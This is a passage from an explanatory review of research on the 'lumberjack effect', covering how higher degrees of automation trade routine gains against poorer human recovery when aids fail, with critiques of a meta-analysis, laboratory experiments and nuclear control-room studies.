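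A rank order cannot show whether recovery worsens steadily or suddenly. Tau would be negative even if recovery stayed constant up to the second-highest degree of automation and then collapsed, and in that case a medium degree would be an excellent choice. The team had described this possibility in its introduction, where designers could get most of the routine benefit without making recovery worse. Yet it argued from the results that each increase in the degree of automation seems to raise the risk of problems on return to manual control, and therefore doubted the advice that medium degrees are best.

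Publication bias could also have distorted the averages. Journals tend to prefer experiments that find an effect, and the paper reports no test for this bias in its sample. The search included asking colleagues for technical reports, which may have reduced the problem.

### The boundary between information and action

The team also asked whether the trade-off was stronger in some kinds of experiment than in others. The strength of the trade-off seemed to depend on whether the automation helped people assess a situation or helped them decide what to do. The participants' training and experience, the number of tasks they had to do at once, and the design of the display did not seem to matter, although the team had too few experiments to rule them out.

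Six experiments compared degrees of automation on both sides of that line, such as an aid that diagnoses a fault and one that also recommends or performs the repair. According to the paper, the average tau for these six was +.68 for routine performance and –.90 for return to manual. The team concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures once automation takes over some or all of the choice of action. It attributed this to the generation effect, the memory advantage of making one's own choices, and advised keeping people partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions where return to manual is a serious concern.

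This is the most practical advice in the paper, but the –.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four have no figure for return to manual. The two are the Berlin experiments, with taus of –0.82 and –1, which average –0.91. Manzey and Onnasch worked on both and were also two of the four researchers who carried out the meta-analysis.

The routine figure draws on all six experiments, but their taus in the table average +0.74, not the reported +0.68. The other ten average +0.37. The routine benefit therefore seems larger in the six that cross the boundary, and the paper slightly understates it.

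Neither Berlin experiment shows that the recovery problem begins where automation starts to select actions. Manzey and colleagues tested three aids. The first diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions needed, and the third also carried them out if the operator agreed. They reported that operators had trouble returning to manual control after using the third aid. This places the loss at the step from recommending actions to carrying them out, one stage later than the boundary in the meta-analysis. The other Berlin experiment, which tested students during the day and after a night without sleep, compared only the first and third aids, so any loss could have arisen either when the aid began listing actions or when it began carrying them out.

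If the risk starts when automation recommends an action, which is where the team put the boundary, then a system that only recommends a treatment is already risky. If it starts when automation carries out the action, a recommendation may be fairly safe as long as people still do the work themselves. The return-to-manual data fit the second reading slightly better, but only one experiment separates the two steps, so this difference deserves little weight.

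The way the team found the boundary is another reason for caution. It looked for a feature shared by experiments with a strong trade-off, then measured the trade-off in the experiments with that feature. A pattern found this way tends to look stronger than it is, because the same data are used to form the idea and to test it. The paper describes the analysis as post hoc, but its abstract presents the boundary as the most interesting finding. New experiments that add one stage at a time and then switch the automation off would be a proper test.

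### Failures that the main measure does not cover

The return-to-manual measure covers only complete breakdowns, not automation that keeps running and gives wrong output. The team counted errors caused by wrong output as lost situation awareness, reasoning that people who follow wrong advice have not realised that the automation made a mistake. The situation awareness measure also included missed problems that the automation should have flagged, and answers to direct questions about the state of the task.

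But people can follow wrong advice for other reasons. Manzey and colleagues distinguished people who fail to check the advice from people who see contradictory information and discount it. Someone in the second group may know a good deal about the situation and still trust the aid more than the evidence.

This mixture makes it hard to use the measure to explain poor recovery. In their 2020 reply to critics, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues described the lumberjack effect as a loss of performance "mediated by" a loss of situation awareness. To test that, researchers need to measure awareness separately from the errors that its loss is supposed to cause. The 2014 team pointed out that two experiments with a marked trade-off also showed a loss of awareness. But the Berlin sleep experiment, which has the largest trade-off in the team's table (taus of +1 for routine performance and –1 for return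 to manual), has a tau of zero for situation awareness.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate association between better situation awareness and better task performance. This makes one part of the explanation plausible, that losing awareness harms performance, but it does not establish that a higher degree of automation causes the loss. The 2014 average of –0.29 is still weak evidence for that.

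Because of how it treated wrong advice, the team also left out results that favour its own claim. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one with airline pilots facing ice on the aircraft and one on military command decisions, in which wrong advice did more harm when it came from a more automated aid. Both are among the eighteen, but the table has no return-to-manual or situation-awareness figure for either, so they count towards the average benefit and not the average cost. A robot-arm study by Li, Wickens and colleagues, which tested abnormal as well as routine situations, also has no return-to-manual figure, although it has a tau of –1 for situation awareness.

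The average of –0.34 therefore describes how people, mostly students in a few laboratories, cope when an aid stops working. It may be too high or too low for aids that keep running but are wrong, because it does not include the experiments that tested this most directly.

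## Experiments on what happens when the aid fails

The 2014 meta-analysis gives some idea of how much recovery worsens as automation increases, but not why. Researchers have proposed three main causes. People may look at less information when an aid handles part of the task. They may follow wrong advice because it comes from a usually reliable machine. They may also remember less about a system when the automation chose the actions. Any of these could lead to a crash or a wrong diagnosis, so experimenters have to record what people looked at and remembered to tell the causes apart, but many experiments record little more than the outcome.

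### Wrong advice that is worse than none

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays meant to help pilots deal with ice on an aircraft. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response.

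Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid. The drop was largest with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots' main error was following the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft that it did not fit. Pilots do not have to search a display for such cues, so a failure to gather information cannot be the whole explanation.

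Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on military command decisions. The experiment compared an aid that organised information with three aids that gave increasing help with the decision. All four improved performance when their advice was right. When it was wrong, people made less accurate decisions than they did without an aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a single best option.

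The pattern also appears when automation moves machinery. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 participants control a simulated robot arm on a spacecraft. One aid recommended camera views and another helped steer the arm, and the experimenters varied the stage of automation for each. In some trials the steering automation failed, and in others the automation meant to keep the arm away from hazards failed. Later stages of automation improved performance and reduced workload when everything worked, but performance dropped severely when the automation failed. Li and colleagues recommended a medium stage. They saw the losses as support for concerns about complacency and automation bias, but people might also steer badly after a failure because they don't know where the arm is or have had little practice.

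*The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance* (Textor, 2020), a master's thesis at Clemson University, reports results for each degree of automation. Eighty-three people dispatched taxis on a computer map. On each trial they had to find the taxi and customer closest to each other while watching for a radio call sign. The least automated aid showed an unsorted list of distances, a more automated one showed the three closest pairs, and the most automated one showed only the closest pair. Each aid was wrong on a fifth of the trials. The table shows how often people chose the correct pair when the map held three taxis and three customers.

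| Aid | Correct choices when the aid was right | Correct choices when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted list of distances | 69% | 73% |
| Three closest pairs | 78% | 75% |
| Single closest pair | 88% | 64% |

The results show both halves of the lumberjack effect. Accuracy rose with each step in automation when the aid was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell only at the most automated step, where the aid offered a single answer. People who received three wrong suggestions did about as well as people who received a list of wrong distances, perhaps because people with three options still had a reason to compare them. Textor had no unaided group, so the experiment cannot show whether a single wrong suggestion was worse than no help.

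### What people stop checking

Manzey and colleagues measured checking directly in their Berlin experiment. They put 56 engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an alarm came on. The student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand during the one-minute repair. Tank levels, flows and graphs stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could see which readings each student opened. They had worked out in advance which readings would settle each diagnosis.

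There were four groups of fourteen students. One group had no aid, one had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one had an aid that also listed the actions to take, and one had an aid that also carried out those actions if the student approved. After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks, with the aids available only in the middle three. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

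| Aid | Average time to order the correct repair | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, list and execution | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Students kept the oxygen in range better when the aid operated the controls for them. They also ordered the correct repair more than seven seconds sooner, although all three aids gave the same diagnosis. They accepted the diagnosis more quickly and spent significantly less time checking than students whose aid only diagnosed the fault. Some of the routine gain from the most automated aid therefore came from checking less, which does no harm as long as the diagnosis is right.

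Over the three blocks, students in all the aided groups clicked open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They still opened about 93 percent of the essential ones, so most of the reduction was sensible. The type of aid mattered only for the hardest faults, where students had to try control actions and watch the results to be sure of the cause. Students whose aid carried out repairs tended to open the readings but skip these tests. This is direct evidence that people check less with a higher degree of automation, but in this experiment they did so only when checking was laborious.

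An earlier experiment with a version of the same simulation suggests that an aid's design can lead operators to check more, not less, as automation increases. Manzey and colleagues report that Lorenz and colleagues (2002) tested an aid that carried out its repair unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Operators could not speed up the repair by approving it quickly, and they spent longer cross-checking than operators with a less automated aid. They also did better when the automation later broke down completely. Differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make these results hard to interpret.

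### Looking without seeing

When the Berlin aids gave the wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using them followed it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Having an aid clearly made students more likely to misdiagnose this fault. The degree of automation made no significant difference, though the most automated aid misled the fewest students.

This is weak evidence that the degree of automation does not matter. Each student saw the wrong diagnosis only once, so one person's choice changed a group's rate by seven percentage points. If the true rates were 40 percent with one aid and 60 percent with another, an experiment would need nearly a hundred people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

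The contrast with the pilots and the taxi dispatchers may also have a real cause. All three Berlin aids gave the same single, specific wrong diagnosis and differed only in what they did next. The command display for pilots added a wrong instruction to the wrong information, and the most automated taxi aid replaced a set of options with one answer. Perhaps people are misled more when a wrong output leaves them less to decide, whatever the automation does afterwards. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied how much the output left people to decide separately from what the automation did next.

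Manzey and colleagues then looked at what the 18 misled students had done before ordering the wrong repair. Seven had left out at least one essential reading. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong but followed it anyway. The students who caught the error had opened about as many readings but slowed down when the readings conflicted with the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

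The researchers suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. In a second experiment, 88 students used only the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student had to report the readings. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not opened all the essential readings. Of the five who had, four could not report correctly what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who caught the error, all but four recalled every essential reading.

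This is unusually direct evidence about a cause, although it comes from few people. It does not establish why the students failed to take in what they saw. After the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues thought it unlikely that the students had interpreted the readings as confirming the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the readings were unambiguous. But three of the four false reports matched what the aid had led the students to expect, so expectation may have played a part.

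Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the essential readings. A rule requiring operators to open them would therefore not have helped these 16. In two similar experiments that Bahner, Manzey and colleagues published in 2008, between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it properly. The share of errors that come from not checking the readings, rather than from checking them without taking them in, evidently varies between experiments.

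### Remembering choices made by the automation

The generation effect, people's better memory for what they have produced themselves, has much less direct support as an explanation for poor recovery. If it applies to operators, someone who chose the last five actions should know more about the state of the system than someone who watched the automation choose them. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary whether the person or the automation chooses, ask people what has been done, and then make the automation fail.

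In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules and knowledge, and then manage when it failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept while using the system strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris judged that the shift from active to passive processing of information was "most likely responsible" for the loss. This explanation is close to the generation effect, but they inferred it from the pattern of results rather than testing it directly. They also suggested that lapses of vigilance, lost skill and changes in the feedback operators receive may contribute to poor recovery.

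In the last block of the first Berlin experiment, all the students worked without an aid again. This partly tested whether choosing actions helps people learn and remember. For two hours, students with the diagnosis-only aid had worked out their own actions, while those with a list of actions had followed it. If choosing had helped, the first group should have done better than the second in the last block. But both groups kept the oxygen in range considerably better than in the first block. Students whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than in the first block.

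All three aided groups also identified faults faster in the last block than in the first, with no significant change in accuracy. They had lost little or nothing by letting an aid diagnose faults for them, but students who had not operated the controls missed out on practice. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber similarly found that people had trouble returning to manual control mainly when automation had carried out the actions.

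These results suggest that lack of practice at the controls matters more than poor memory for choices, but the evidence is thin. Manzey and colleagues called the signs of an effect weak, and they got a significant result by combining two groups and comparing them with the third. They also withdrew the aid during a break between blocks, not in the middle of a fault. Their students had to handle new faults unaided but did not have to work out what the automation had been doing when it stopped, which is the task the generation effect should impair most.

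Over months or years people may also lose the manual skill itself, as Bainbridge feared, and sessions of a few hours cannot measure that.

A related idea is that people struggle after a failure because they suddenly have to hold the whole task in their heads again. If so, people with less working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it, should struggle more. Textor tested this by comparing 43 students with 40 people whose average age was 72. The older group averaged 23 on a 75-point test of working memory, against 34 for the students, but wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. The older group took about nine seconds over each taxi decision, against five or six for the students, and responded to fewer radio calls, so they may have compensated by concentrating on the main task. Textor concluded that something other than working memory may cause the lumberjack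 effect.

### Experiments in which the pattern did not appear

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, found little sign of complacency among 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots followed a flight path and watched lights and gauges while a computer handled ground targets. In one condition, the computer found the target and chose a weapon, but the pilot decided when to fire. In the other, the computer also fired the weapon. Each of these trials had six targets, and the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last one.

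When the computer did everything, the pilots reported its mistakes almost perfectly, and only one failed to notice the wrong weapon. But Hancock had told them beforehand that he would ask how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, so they had a strong reason to watch. The trials lasted only six minutes, and the pilots had nothing to correct afterwards. The experiment shows that pilots can monitor full automation for a short time when they know that someone will ask them about it, but it does not show how they would cope with an unexpected failure. The pilots were also slightly slower on another task under full automation, taking 3.8 seconds to respond to an abnormal light or gauge, compared with 3.3 seconds when they kept control of the firing.

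The results of a 2022 experiment with simulated drones conflicted more directly with the lumberjack effect. Participants worked with three degrees of automation, and one group had reliable automation while another experienced failures. Both the degree of automation and the failures affected performance, but the effect of failures did not differ significantly across the three degrees.

A result like this could mean that failures do the same damage at every degree of automation, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. The lumberjack effect is the claim that a failure harms performance more at a higher degree of automation. Testing it requires comparing the drop in performance at one degree with the drop at another. When every condition uses different people, detecting a difference between these drops takes about four times as many people as detecting an average difference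 of the same size.

The taxi experiment also had mixed results. On harder trials, with six taxis and six customers, the harm wrong advice did to performance did not depend significantly on the degree of automation. Textor had expected it to, because people with more to do should rely more on an aid. She suspected that these trials were too difficult for the participants. Workload ratings, some of which were lost to a technical fault, did not differ between the harder and easier trials, although the participants' accuracy did.

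Textor also cites a 2016 experiment by Pak and colleagues in which older adults did not do worse when the automation failed. Her explanation is that the experiment used only two degrees of automation and kept workload low. Her own results support the first part of this explanation, since the harm appeared only with a more automated aid than Pak and colleagues had used.

### The first failure and the ones that follow

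The second Berlin experiment tested Wickens's claim that the first failure is the worst. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In both groups, the aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before it failed at the end. The researchers told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks so that they couldn't guess when the session would actually end.

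| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure in the session | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure in the session | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In total, nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Manzey and colleagues report a probability below .03 that chance would produce such a gap. Their test is approximate with numbers this small, and an exact test gives .049, just under the usual .05 threshold.

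The students' behaviour fits the same account. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those for whom the aid had failed early opened 97.4 percent of the essential readings, while the others opened 92.0 percent. Their trust in the aid, which they rated on a ten-point scale, dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly, but they kept checking almost everything even as it returned.

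Manzey and colleagues had expected students who never saw a failure to check less and less, because each correct diagnosis would increase their trust and skipping a check would have no bad consequences. The students' trust did rise, but the number of correct diagnoses did not significantly affect how many followed the wrong one. Among students with no earlier failure, fewer were misled after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. The experiment thus supports the idea that a first failure is worse than a second, but not that a longer run of correct diagnoses makes the first one worse. However, the longer run took only two hours, and an operator may work with a reliable system for years.

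Experiments in which the aid fails repeatedly within a session measure how people perform when they expect errors. Each taxi dispatcher heard that the aid was not perfectly reliable, then saw about 60 wrong suggestions in 300 trials. Most must soon have realised that it was often wrong, yet with the single suggestion they still chose correctly far less often when the aid was wrong. Such experiments give many measurements per person, so their averages are fairly precise, and they are a reasonable guide to performance with an aid that makes mistakes every day.

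The Berlin experiments, where the failure came as a surprise, more closely resemble working with an aid that fails once in several years. Experimenters can surprise each participant only once, so they get one response per person and need many more participants to compare degrees of automation. Researchers have therefore measured responses to rare, unexpected failures less precisely than responses to frequent ones, although the rare failures matter most where safety is critical.

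Manzey and colleagues suggested applying the difference between first and later failures to training, by letting operators see an aid fail before they depend on it. Bahner and colleagues found that people more often relied on an aid's diagnoses without properly checking them if they had never seen it fail during training. In the second Berlin experiment, though, at most 20 correct diagnoses separated the two failures, so participants had no time to forget the first one, as an operator might after a year in which the aid was always right.

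## The nuclear control-room study that found no trade-off

Most of the experiments described so far tested students who had learned a simulated task within a day or two. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had questioned the scales of automation in the 2018 debate, doubted that such results apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room of a whole plant. The operators handled a fault about equally well at every degree of automation, and their situation awareness rose as automation increased.

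The article appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2020. Its data come from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, according to the slides of a 2018 talk by Jamieson and Skraaning, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. They reanalysed the data to test the lumberjack effect, which the original experiment was not designed to do.

### What the crews did

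Nuclear operators follow written procedures that list the checks and actions for each situation. In the experiment, a computerised system displayed these procedures on a screen and could take over part of the work. Eight three-operator crews each used it in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

In each scenario the crew first tested the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. They opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that every relief valve had closed. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew could isolate it by closing a second valve, called the block valve. A disturbance followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a condenser cooling pump, and the relief system came into use. With one valve stuck open, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of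 coolant. Later the reactor shut down automatically, the relief valves opened again, and the crew had to repeat the fix. The scenario had four variants, with different valves and disturbances, which the experimenters randomly assigned to the conditions.

| Measure | Prediction of the lumberjack effect as automation increases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Slower | No significant change |
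| Task performance | Worse | No significant change |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher |
| Workload | Lower | No significant change |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Disputed | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of difficulty caused by being out of the loop | Disputed | More difficulty |

Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey raised five objections in the same issue of the journal. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Mica Endsley took up four of the objections in 2024. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, agreed with some of them but also praised Jamieson and Skraaning's attempt to test experts.

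### A stuck valve and a stalled procedure

Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve had failed, not the automation. They thought the study should have made the procedure system itself stop or make an error, such as suggesting a wrong step. An aid that keeps working while people manage a fault might well help them more when it does more. The crews' steady performance would then not be evidence against the lumberjack effect.

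Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the open valve also stopped the automation. The procedure system signaled the valves to close, but one stayed open, and the system could not proceed to its next step. Endsley, otherwise a severe critic of the study, agreed with them on this point because many real automation failures look like this.

The objection still holds in a narrower form. The crews were testing the relief valves when one of them stuck, and the test required them to check that each valve had closed. This was much like returning to manual control when the cause of the trouble is obvious. The pilots in the icing experiment and the students in Berlin, by contrast, had an aid that kept running but was wrong. The control-room result is therefore weak evidence about how crews would perform with a procedure system that reports an open valve as closed.

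Endsley also doubted that the fault was still a surprise after the first scenario, because every crew met a stuck valve four times. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that crews who had learned the solution would have handled the later scenarios easily. Some crews never thought of the block valve, and others used it late or did not use it again in the next variant. The task therefore stayed difficult, but the crews could still have been on the alert for a fault. In the second Berlin experiment, fewer students followed a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen one.

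Each crew's first scenario would be the best evidence about surprise, but with eight crews and four conditions, only about two crews can have started in each condition. Endsley also complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had not reported a test for order effects. They had randomised the order, which is a legitimate way to deal with the problem, and they conceded that balancing the orders more systematically would have been good practice.

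### Judging importance as a measure of awareness

The rise in situation awareness is the study's most surprising result because it is the opposite of what was predicted. The researchers measured awareness with a questionnaire after each scenario. Operators rated how important various plant readings had been on a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted how often these ratings agreed with experts' judgment.

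Wickens and colleagues argued that this measure reflects general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its current state. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that operators answered only at the end, so they might have worked out what had happened long after it mattered.

Both points describe the questionnaire fairly, but the complaint about general knowledge does not explain the result. Every operator worked in all four conditions, with much the same general knowledge in each. That knowledge could easily hide an effect by blurring the differences between conditions, but it is unlikely to produce a steady rise. More plausibly, the more automated versions of the system led operators to the relevant readings, and the operators learned from this which ones the experts would pick. Nobody has tested this. If it is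 right, the operators did learn something useful from the automation, though perhaps not what they would need if it misled them.

Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire on practical grounds. The usual method, freezing the simulation to ask operators questions, disrupts their work. Halden researchers had tried tracking operators' eyes to see whether they looked at the relevant displays. In two studies the eye-tracking scores correlated moderately with answers given during a freeze, but scoring eye movements by hand took too long, so the researchers developed the questionnaire. Those correlations support the eye tracking, not the questionnaire that replaced it. Jamieson and Skraaning also said that no measure of situation awareness is properly validated for process control, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures. Both claims are true, but they are reasons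 to trust all of these results less. Jamieson and Skraaning had posted the study's scales and instruments online in 2019, so others can examine them, but posting them does not validate them.

The statistical evidence for the rise is weaker than it appears in the debate. The slides report an F value of 2.68 and a probability of .05 for a test of all four conditions together, but the recalculated probability is about .054, slightly above the usual threshold. In 2024 Jamieson and Skraaning instead cited a test for a steady linear rise, with a probability of .01, and said that the effect accounted for 30 percent of the variation. The slides print the same 30 percent beside the F value of 2.68, but that F value implies only about 11 percent, so the larger figure probably belongs to the linear test. A linear test is more sensitive when scores climb evenly, but it treats the four degrees of automation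 as equally spaced when they have only a rank order.

The analysis seems to have counted individual operators, not crews, as separate observations. The F value has 63 degrees of freedom for error. Twenty-four operators in three crew roles would give 63, while eight crews would give 21. Three people who have just worked through the same emergency together will probably give similar answers, so their ratings contain less information than those of three strangers. The true p-value may therefore be higher than .054.

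One of Endsley's criticisms fails. She took the large overlap between the confidence intervals for the four conditions as a sign of a weak effect. But those intervals include the differences between people, which drop out of the comparison when the same people work in every condition. If every operator scored slightly higher with more automation, the rise would be real even if the operators differed so much that the intervals overlapped almost completely.

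### What the operators thought

Operators rated their cooperation with the automation lower as the degree of automation increased, and the degree of automation accounted for 41 percent of the variation in these ratings. They also reported more of the difficulties that come with being out of the loop, and here it accounted for 20 percent. The statistical evidence for these two effects is much stronger than for the rise in situation awareness.

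Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the one set of results that fitted the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lumberjack model makes no predictions about how people feel. Operators might dislike automation because it is new to them, they have a low opinion of automation in general, or they sense what the experimenters expect.

Loft offered a reason to take the ratings seriously. Skilled people adapt to a heavier load by changing how they work, for instance by postponing less urgent tasks, so their performance can stay level while their spare capacity shrinks. Operators may notice this before it shows up in any measure of performance. On that reading, the ratings are a warning about how operators would perform in a worse emergency than the simulated one.

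The objection holds against the claim that the results "fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model". It does not show that recovery would have suffered, because operators may find a system awkward and still handle its failures well. Jamieson and Skraaning's own explanation also weakens their case, because if the operators disliked the automation for being unfamiliar, they had not had time to become complacent about it.

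### How much eight crews can show

Wickens and colleagues asked for evidence that eight crews were enough to reveal an effect, and Endsley pressed the point harder.

Their worry is justified. With eight crews, a comparison of two degrees of automation has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences, which would be a very large effect. If the average were half a standard deviation, the chance would be about 23 percent. Small samples are normal in this field because licensed operators are scarce and expensive. *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (Converse, 1995), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also used eight teams of two licensed operators each.

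In reply, Jamieson and Skraaning refused to calculate the test's power from its own results. Statisticians generally agree that such a calculation is pointless, because a test with a high p-value will always appear to have had low power. They accepted that power may have been low for response time and task performance, so they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They put the power of this larger analysis at 0.94, and degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70).

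This is a good answer, and Endsley did not address it. It makes a large effect on these crews' performance unlikely, but the power of 0.94 assumes an effect of a certain size, and the experiment could have missed a smaller one. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. They may be right, but a modest loss of performance would matter in a reactor emergency.

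Loft recommended Bayesian statistics to help resolve the argument. An ordinary significance test cannot distinguish between no effect and too few data to detect one. A Bayes factor measures how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the data are ten times as likely if automation makes no difference as they are if it does. Loft counts a factor above 3 as weak evidence, above 5 as moderate and above 10 as strong. He wanted researchers to apply the method to the existing studies of professionals.

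He did not do the calculation, but a simple case shows what to expect. Suppose eight crews had performed exactly equally well, on average, at two degrees of automation. Under the usual default assumption, in which a real effect is as likely to be larger than 0.7 standard deviations as smaller, the Bayes factor for no difference is 2.97. Even a perfect null result from eight crews would therefore fall just short of weak evidence. The larger data set could give stronger evidence. The Bayes factor also depends on the effect size that the analyst considers plausible beforehand, which is why Jamieson and Skraaning were wary of the method. Still, anyone with the data could easily repeat the calculation under a range of such assumptions, which would show readers how much the conclusion depends on them.

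### The missing routine trials

Jamieson and Skraaning stated that they did not measure routine performance, so Wickens and colleagues were right that the study cannot test the full trade-off. The study can still test whether recovery gets worse with more automation, which is the part that matters for safety.

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe an earlier Halden experiment that measured both routine work and failure recovery. It tested automated procedures in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Participants did routine work more efficiently with the automated procedures, while the degree of automation had no effect on their performance after a failure, their situation awareness or their workload. If this pattern were reliable, designers could use automation to make routine work more efficient without making operators worse at handling failures.

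The study is not reliable evidence, though. The reported test has 2 and 10 degrees of freedom, which implies only six participants. One slide lists them as licensed operators, but another describes them as mostly engineers. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, so some may have avoided the automation the experiment was meant to test. The Halden project's own report called for more sensitive measures.

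A third Halden study, from 2009, used far more automation. The automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Researchers searched the records for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop, including poor task performance and an expert's observations during the run. They identified 17 probable cases among 144, but after experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that the expected performance losses were absent. The slides include no comparison with a less automated plant, so the study cannot show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

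### Other experiments with computerised procedures

Some experiments on automated nuclear procedures have come closer to the laboratory pattern. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave 20 nuclear engineering students three versions of an emergency procedure. One was on paper, one showed the same pages on a screen with links between them, and one also displayed the readings needed for each step. The students dealt with a simulated rupture of a steam generator tube, an accident that can release radioactive coolant. At a random moment the experimenters froze the simulation and asked them about the state of the plant.

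The students performed best with the most automated procedure and worst with paper. But their situation awareness fell as automation increased. They noticed less of what was on the other screens and were worse at predicting what would happen next, although they understood the plant equally well in all three conditions. Qing and colleagues suggest that when the procedure automatically gave students the relevant readings, they stopped looking for anything else.

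They also report that mental load fell as automation increased, but only physical demand differed significantly between the procedures when they analysed the six parts of their workload questionnaire separately. The students did less searching and page-turning, but there is little evidence that automation reduced their mental effort.

The awareness result contradicts the one from Halden, and the experiments differ too much to say why. Qing and colleagues tested students one at a time and questioned them during the accident, whereas Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed crews and questioned them afterwards, about importance rather than current values. The conflict may have as much to do with the measures as with the participants. Qing and colleagues also did not make the automation fail, so it is unknown whether the students' lower awareness would have harmed their recovery.

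The effect on workload is no clearer. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, had students carry out an emergency procedure with two kinds of automation. One waited for their consent before acting, and the other acted by itself except in particular circumstances. Overall workload did not differ significantly. Students felt more time pressure with the more automated version (28 against 19 on a 100-point scale), but they responded about a fifth faster to a second task, which would normally indicate a lighter load. Perhaps automation that sets its own pace makes people feel hurried while leaving them with less to do.

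Schreck and colleagues also found that people's scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated at about 0.4 with their trust in either version of the automation. How much people rely on a system may therefore depend partly on their disposition, and eight crews are too few to average out such differences. Students who gave consent reported less workload than students in an earlier experiment without automation, but the earlier students had worked in crews of three, so automation may not be the reason.

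Two further studies support intermediate designs. Hall (2023), at Idaho National Laboratory, compared three types of computerised procedure and found some benefits for the type that displayed plant indicators but had no built-in controls. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, studied another complex control environment and found that perceived workload fell with more automation in both normal and disrupted periods. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation, but Balfe and colleagues thought that a middle level might provide much of the benefit at lower cost. The disruptions were in the controlled process rather than the automation, so this study too leaves recovery from automation failure largely untested.

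### Whether other professionals show the effect

Jamieson and Skraaning supported their conclusion with four studies of professionals or military personnel from the 2014 meta-analysis. One is the drone-routing experiment that Calhoun and two colleagues published in 2009, which was the exception among the routine results. Its six participants were not experts in the task. According to Endsley, they tended to respond more slowly at higher degrees of automation when the automation was unreliable, but the difference was not significant (p = .16). The study is therefore evidence against the routine half of the lumberjack effect and slight evidence for the failure half, but both are weak because it had only six participants.

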